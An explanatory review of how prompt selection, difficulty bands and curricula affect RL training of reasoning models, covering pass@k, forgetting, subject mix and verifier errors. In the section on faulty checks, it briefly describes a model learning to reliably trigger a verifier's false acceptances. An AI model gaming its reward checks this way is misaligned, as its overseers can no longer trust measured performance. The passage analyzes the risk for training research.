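*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rollouts and hours. Its method, HIVE, shortlists prompts using past rewards and how uncertain the model was while writing its earlier answers. The current model then reads each shortlisted prompt without answering it, and HIVE keeps the half whose wording is least predictable to the model. This check takes less than a second per step.

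With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HIVE used 3.9 million rollouts and took 86 hours, while dynamic sampling used 13.1 million rollouts and took 198 hours. Dynamic sampling used 3.4 times as many rollouts but took only 2.3 times as long, because training and other work besides generating rollouts took about 45 hours in both runs. A run that filtered problems only once, before training, took 111 hours but reached an average accuracy of only 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for dynamic sampling.

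HIVE averaged 59.7% across six benchmarks, but its lead over dynamic sampling comes almost entirely from MATH500, where it scored 93.0% against 82.9%. On the other five, HIVE averaged 53.1% and dynamic sampling 52.8%. The main comparison is good evidence that a developer can match dynamic sampling with less compute, but it has no plain GRPO run, so it doesn't show how much either method gains over ordinary training.

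A curriculum can also make each training step slower. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid needlessly long reasoning. Steps took about 1,400 seconds with a curriculum and 600 to 800 without one, and accuracy on MATH500 was similar. The model trained with the curriculum wrote longer answers, which may explain some of the extra time.

Much less evidence comes from outside mathematics or from larger models. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to call software tools, and HIVE scored about as well as dynamic sampling with 4.8 times fewer rollouts. ScaleRL's curves remained predictable in a joint run on mathematics and code, and on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that activates only part of its network for each token. Those runs used the whole recipe, so we can't tell from them what filtering or retirement contributed.

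### Pass@1 and pass@k

Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. For a problem the model solves with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves an easier problem half the time and a harder one once in 20 attempts on average. Training raises the easier problem's pass rate to 0.95 and cuts the harder one's to 0.005. The average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 47.8%, but the average pass@64 falls from 98% to 64%.

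*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this kind of polarization to explain a 2025 result from Yue and colleagues, in which RLVR raised pass@1 but the original models overtook the trained ones on pass@k at large k. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), they saw this across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes the opposing view, that long enough training expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the original.

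Prompt selection bears on this dispute because the most useful pass rate depends on k. Differentiating pass@k and inserting the earlier formula for the gradient of p gives

gradient of pass@k = k × p(1−p)ᵏ × (average g₊ − average g₋)

The multiplier is largest at a pass rate of p = 1/(k+1). For pass@1, the peak is at 0.5, and the multiplier is the usual learnability score. For pass@16, the peak is at about 0.06. The pass@16 multiplier is almost zero at p = 0.5, because 16 attempts at such a prompt almost always include a success. Selecting prompts with pass rates around 0.5 therefore suits pass@1 but does very little directly to improve pass@16.

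*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that updates on any prompt with at least one correct rollout cannot raise pass@k at large k. This is nearly true for the prompt itself if k is large enough. For example, a prompt with a pass rate of 1/16 has a pass@16 of 64%, but its pass@256 is practically 100%. The argument leaves out that training on the prompt could still raise the pass rate on other problems. GRPO also gets no correctness signal from a group without a success, so the argument applies equally with or without dynamic sampling.

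The most direct test is in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which measures pass@k up to 256 with and without a curriculum. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 3.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| Curriculum | 6.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

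The curriculum didn't improve pass@1 while lowering pass@k here, but its largest lead is four problems out of 30, and that lead disappears at 256 attempts. The results for another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, are hard to trust because after curriculum training it scored 0% on AIME 2025 and 22.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, far too low for a model built for this kind of reasoning. A tight limit on answer length probably cut off most of its answers.

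*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compares 15 training mixtures on logic tasks. On analogy problems, the model's pass rate before RLVR rose from about 0.10 with one attempt to 0.65 with 128. Nearly all the trained models scored about 0.85 regardless of the number of attempts, which the paper calls mode collapse because further attempts no longer find new solutions. They still outperformed the original model at 128 attempts. The model trained on one mixture avoided the collapse, scoring about 0.55 with one attempt and 0.85 with 128, but its greater variety did not help it solve more problems than the others. On inductive reasoning, the original model nearly matched the trained models at 128 attempts. The mixtures differ in the depth and complexity of their problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtering by the current pass rate has the same effect.

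## How selection narrows the training distribution

A model can learn almost entirely from algebra even when its dataset contains arithmetic, algebra and geometry in sensible proportions. The mix of subjects among prompts in the pool can differ from the mix among groups in the batch, and neither measures how much each subject contributes to the gradient.

### Arithmetic, algebra and geometry in one pool

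Suppose half the prompts in a pool are arithmetic problems with a pass rate of 0.95, 30% are algebra problems at 0.5, and 20% are geometry problems at 0.02. With eight rollouts per group, 34% of arithmetic groups, 99% of algebra groups and 15% of geometry groups are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect rollouts. A band from 0.25 to 0.75, or two to six correct rollouts, accepts 6% of arithmetic groups, 93% of algebra groups and 1% of geometry groups.

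| | Arithmetic | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, and a batch without selection | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Batch after dropping uniform groups | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| Batch under the band | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| Gradient, with or without uniform groups | 23% | 73% | 4% |
| Gradient under the band | 7.9% | 91.5% | 0.6% |

The last two rows weight each group by the variance of its rewards, which sets the multiplier on its update. How far the model moves also depends on how its correct and incorrect rollouts differ. Uniform groups have a multiplier of zero, so dropping them leaves the shares at 23/73/4. This is consistent with the earlier result that dynamic sampling doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the shares to 28/67/5.

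Even a developer who never filters problems trains mostly on algebra. Dropping groups with uniform rewards makes this visible in the batch, and the difficulty band further narrows the range of problems that contribute to the gradient.

A subject's share of the batch can also be misleading. In a batch of 512, ordinary GRPO yields about 15 mixed geometry groups, and the band yields only three. Dynamic sampling uses twice as many rollouts and yields about 31, even though geometry's share of the batch falls from 20% to 6%.

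An online band changes the mix of subjects in the batch as the model improves. If the pass rate rises to 0.9 on algebra and 0.1 on geometry, the batch becomes 23% arithmetic, 46% algebra and 31% geometry. But the model first has to improve at geometry with only three geometry groups per update and whatever carries over from algebra.

Some developers narrow the mix of training problems on purpose. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes models for physics-olympiad problems with images, removes prompts with a success rate above 0.7, then lowers that limit in stages to concentrate training on the hardest prompts.

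### KL, format and practice

Discarding a group can remove useful training signals, even if its correctness reward contributes little or nothing. A KL penalty, for example, restrains the model only on the text in the batch. Under the band, about 90% of that text is algebra and 9% is arithmetic, while the pool is 50% arithmetic. Updates on algebra can change how the model does arithmetic, and the penalty then has little arithmetic text through which to counteract it.

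Selection also narrows the data for format and length rewards if the filter counts only correct answers. Without the discarded arithmetic groups, the model learns about length mostly from algebra, and those habits may not carry over to arithmetic. Losing these groups isn't always bad, since GRPO can turn a trivial difference in style into a full-strength update.

The band also removes most of the practice on skills the model has nearly mastered. Of the mixed arithmetic groups, 83% have exactly seven correct rollouts, so the band excludes them. Ordinary GRPO would have strongly penalized the one incorrect rollout in each.

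An online band can bring problems back into training if the model gets worse at them. For example, if the model's pass rate on arithmetic slips from 0.95 to 0.85, the band accepts 34% of arithmetic groups instead of 6%. Retiring prompts or filtering them offline removes this safeguard.

### Evidence that models forget solved prompts

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied this kind of decline in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They call a prompt mastered if every rollout in its group is correct. When they revisited mastered prompts later in training, 269 of 1,275 visits (21%) produced a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts.

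This doesn't establish that the model forgot anything. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.97 would produce mixed groups about as often, and one group of all-correct answers is enough for it to count as mastered. Qin and colleagues also counted the validation problems that the model had once solved but now got wrong, and that number rose steadily under GRPO. It would rise for a while even if the model never changed, because repeated testing gives the model more chances to solve, at least once, each problem it solves only some of the time.

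Their controlled comparison is more convincing. They trained from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The share of prompts with all 16 rollouts correct was lower when review was delayed, and the gap grew with the delay. Lucky groups can't explain the gap, since both versions used the same prompts. But some of it may come from extra practice in the immediate version rather than forgetting in the delayed one.

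Qin and colleagues then built a review method called ReMind. Each newly mastered prompt has a one-in-four chance of joining a queue, and every fifth step, prompts from the queue replace up to a tenth of the batch. A prompt leaves the queue if all its new rollouts are correct and otherwise goes to the back. The number of rollouts per step stays the same. These are average scores on eight image-text benchmarks:

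| Training method | Without ReMind | With ReMind |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25 | 64.06 |
| DAPO | 61.02 | 64.46 |
| VCRL | 63.42 | 64.96 |

VCRL is a curriculum that favors prompts with high reward variance, so the last row is the closest test of whether mastered prompts help a model that otherwise trains on learnable ones. The gain in that row is 1.5 points.

The 3.8-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small change. Reviews made up about 2% of training prompts, and only about a fifth of them gave mixed groups, so less than 0.5% of prompts supplied the extra correctness signal. Three further ReMind runs all scored close to 64.2, but Qin and colleagues compared them with a single GRPO result. Reviewing random prompts from earlier in training scored 62.92, which is 2.7 points above GRPO. The GRPO score may have been low by chance. ReMind's lead of 1.1 points over random review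 is probably a better estimate of what its queue adds.

A more careful measurement used 64 attempts at each validation problem. The untrained model solved 292 of the problems at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. Of these, the GRPO model failed every attempt at 11.0% and the ReMind model at 6.8%, a difference of about 12 problems.

Training only on hard problems carries a similar risk. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that prolonged training on hard problems can improve pass@k but lowers pass@1, and suggests that the model forgets easier problems. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results from training only on problems that the model had failed 128 times. These experiments vary the difficulty of the training set or the amount of review, not the width of a band, so they don't show how much forgetting a typical band would cause.

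### Overfitting to selected questions

Choosing from a narrow set of questions can also lead to overfitting. Foster and colleagues filled half of each batch from a stock of learnable questions, which they reused for several steps, and the model overfit to those questions even though the other half of each batch was random.

When LILO selected questions afresh at every step, it left the ratio of training to test accuracy unchanged. If the selected questions had taught narrower skills, test accuracy should have been lower for the same training accuracy. But the training and test questions were all mathematics, so this result doesn't rule out losses in other subjects.

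Qin and colleagues provide a little evidence on broader abilities. On four benchmarks of general image understanding, the untrained model averaged 58.28 and plain GRPO 60.22. DAPO, which drops uniform groups, scored practically the same as GRPO at 60.20, while VCRL, which favors high-variance prompts, scored 61.68, though the table gives only one result per method. Averages like these can hide losses in particular subjects. Bae and colleagues tested their pass-rate bands only on mathematics and leave programming and science to future work.

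### Easy and rare paths in a toy model

Selection can also affect which methods a model uses to solve a problem. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this in a very simple model of reasoning, where a solution is a path through a series of states from the question to the answer. Every step on an easy path has a high probability, while a hard path includes at least one step that the model rarely takes. Some questions have only hard solutions.

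Bu and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty eventually pushes the probability of every hard path arbitrarily close to zero, so the model fails the questions that need those paths. This happens because easy paths are correct on more questions and therefore get larger advantages. The proof assumes that a path's chance of being correct is proportional to the model's probability of taking it. This assumption plausibly describes common methods, but it already contains much of the bias that the theorem derives.

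They also analyze a rule that discards a sampled path once the model gives it a high enough probability. In theory, this keeps every valid path for the target task reasonably likely but erodes performance on other tasks that share some of the same states. A suitable KL penalty preserves both the valid paths and performance on the other tasks. The rule is only loosely related to dynamic sampling, which doesn't depend on how the model solved a prompt.

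A small simulation with two tasks gave these shares of sampled paths:

| Training on the first task | First task, easy and valid | First task, hard and valid | Second task, valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 8.1% | 21.1% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| With rejection of likely paths | 49.6% | 17.4% | 32.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 55.9% |

Contrary to the theory, rejection did not erode the second task here. Bu and colleagues attribute this to the tiny state space, in which the two tasks share many steps. But a third of rejection's paths on the first task were invalid, compared with 3% for PPO. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to large models. The theory is a reason to check whether a model still uses varied methods, but it doesn't establish that a pass-rate band would preserve them.

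### Faulty checks inside the band

A pass rate includes every rewarded answer, regardless of how the model reached it, so guesses and flawed reasoning can put a prompt inside the band. If a model guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, 63% of groups of eight answers will have a pass rate inside a band from 0.25 to 0.75.

Errors by the verifier can have an even larger effect. Let f be the share of incorrect answers it accepts and r the share of correct answers it rejects. If these errors are random,

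measured pass rate = f + (1 − f − r) × p

on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that such errors mostly slow learning as long as 1 − f − r is positive. But they also distort selection, because a prompt the model never solves now has a measured pass rate of f instead of zero.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of those studies, a language model that judged answers to MATH-500 problems accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Suppose each rollout had those error rates independently. The band would then accept the following shares of groups:

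| True pass rate | Average measured pass rate | Accepted with a perfect verifier | Accepted with this verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 93% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0% | 38% |

The band would accept nearly as many groups from prompts the model cannot solve as from prompts it solves half the time. For prompts the model never solves or always solves, all the differences in reward within a group would come from the verifier's mistakes.

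The rule-based checkers common in mathematics are much better at avoiding false acceptances. In the same study, one of them accepted no incorrect answers on MATH-500 but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Many of these checkers' mistakes depend on notation. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the reference answer. If a model always solves a problem but writes the answer as 1/2 half the time and as 0.5 the other half, a strict checker can give it a measured pass rate of 0.5, and training on that prompt then teaches the model notation. In one experiment, models learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

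Selection can make faulty prompts more common in training batches as training goes on. Suppose 5% of a pool has checks so erratic that the measured pass rate stays near 0.5 whatever the model does. The band accepts 93% of groups from these prompts. If it accepts 31% of groups from sound prompts, as in the arithmetic, algebra and geometry pool, faulty prompts make up 14% of the batch. Once the model has mastered most of the sound prompts and the band accepts only 10% of their groups, that share reaches 33%. Retiring mastered prompts won't help, because the faulty ones rarely look mastered.

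If a model learns to reliably trigger false acceptances on a prompt, its pass rate on that prompt rises to 1. The selection band then excludes the prompt, and a retirement rule may remove it, but neither undoes the behavior the model has learned.

### Wrong reference answers

Filtering removes some wrong labels but can keep the ones that mislead the model. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes active wrong labels, which the model's rollouts can reach, from inactive ones, which they can't. An inactive label makes every rollout fail, so dynamic sampling discards the group, which would have produced no correctness gradient anyway. An active label can produce a mixed group, which the filter keeps, so training rewards the wrong answer.

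Experiments seem to disagree about how much harm active labels do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, test performance stayed close to that of training on clean labels when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports losses of 8 to 10% from artificial errors and 6 to 12% from real ones, and finds that existing RLVR algorithms handle these errors no better than plain GRPO.

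The amount of noise explains much of the difference. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the second study, wrong labels taken from the model's own errors lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. A modest share of wrong labels may therefore do little harm, but selecting problems within a band can make that share much larger in the batch than in the pool.

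A direct test would be to train models on the same partly mislabeled pool with and without a pass-rate band, then compare their accuracy and the share of wrong labels in their batches. Gupta and Joshi's survey doesn't describe such a test.

A stronger model can help find suspicious prompts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) removes prompts that a strong model consistently fails, because these are often ambiguous or mislabeled. Comparing a weak model with a strong one could also expose some active wrong labels inside the band. If the weak model earns the reward 40% of the time and the much stronger one never does, the stored answer is probably a common mistake. Removing every prompt that the strong model consistently fails will also remove some sound but very hard problems.

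### Quotas and random prompts

The most direct way to preserve a mix of subjects is to set a quota for each. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes an offline filter that keeps problems with a pass rate above 0 and at most 0.8. Combinatorics originally made up half the data, so the developers sampled the problems to give equal shares to number theory, combinatorics, algebra and geometry.

An equal mix of subjects in the training set won't stay equal if an online band selects from it. With equal numbers of arithmetic, algebra and geometry prompts at the pass rates in the first example, the band would produce a batch with 6% arithmetic, 93% algebra and 1% geometry. The quota has to apply to the accepted groups to control the batch's mix.

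A subject quota can be practical with dynamic sampling. Keeping the original 50/30/20 mix in a batch of 512 mixed groups requires about 1,600 generated groups, compared with 1,030 without a quota. The quota changes the gradient shares from 23/73/4 to 41/44/15. Under the band, the same quota requires about 14,500 generated groups instead of 1,650, mostly because only one geometry group in a hundred has at least two correct rollouts. A developer who wants to preserve a mix of subjects would therefore do better to drop only uniform groups or use different limits for different subjects.

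Filtering subjects by different limits can change the mix of training problems. The cross-domain study compares the pass rates of a strong and a weak model. For mathematics, it removes a problem if the strong model solves it at least 75% of the time and the two pass rates differ by no more than 37.5 percentage points. For science, where it describes the verifier as less reliable, it removes any problem with a difference below 50 points. A problem that the strong model solves 90% of the time and the weak model 50% would therefore be kept for mathematics but removed for science. The stricter filter may improve the quality of the science data, but it also leaves less of it.

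Adding random prompts is simpler than setting quotas, but it does less to restore a neglected subject. If a tenth of the 512 groups are random and the rest come from the band, the batch contains between four and five mixed geometry groups, compared with three under the band alone. The random groups are more useful for noticing when the model gets worse at something, and they let a KL penalty apply to a wider range of text.

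Bae and colleagues' online filter has another safeguard: it tries the least-visited prompts first, and a visit counts even if the group's pass rate falls outside the band. The system therefore keeps generating new rollouts for rejected prompts and can resume training on them if their pass rates move into the band, although a training batch may still contain very few of them.
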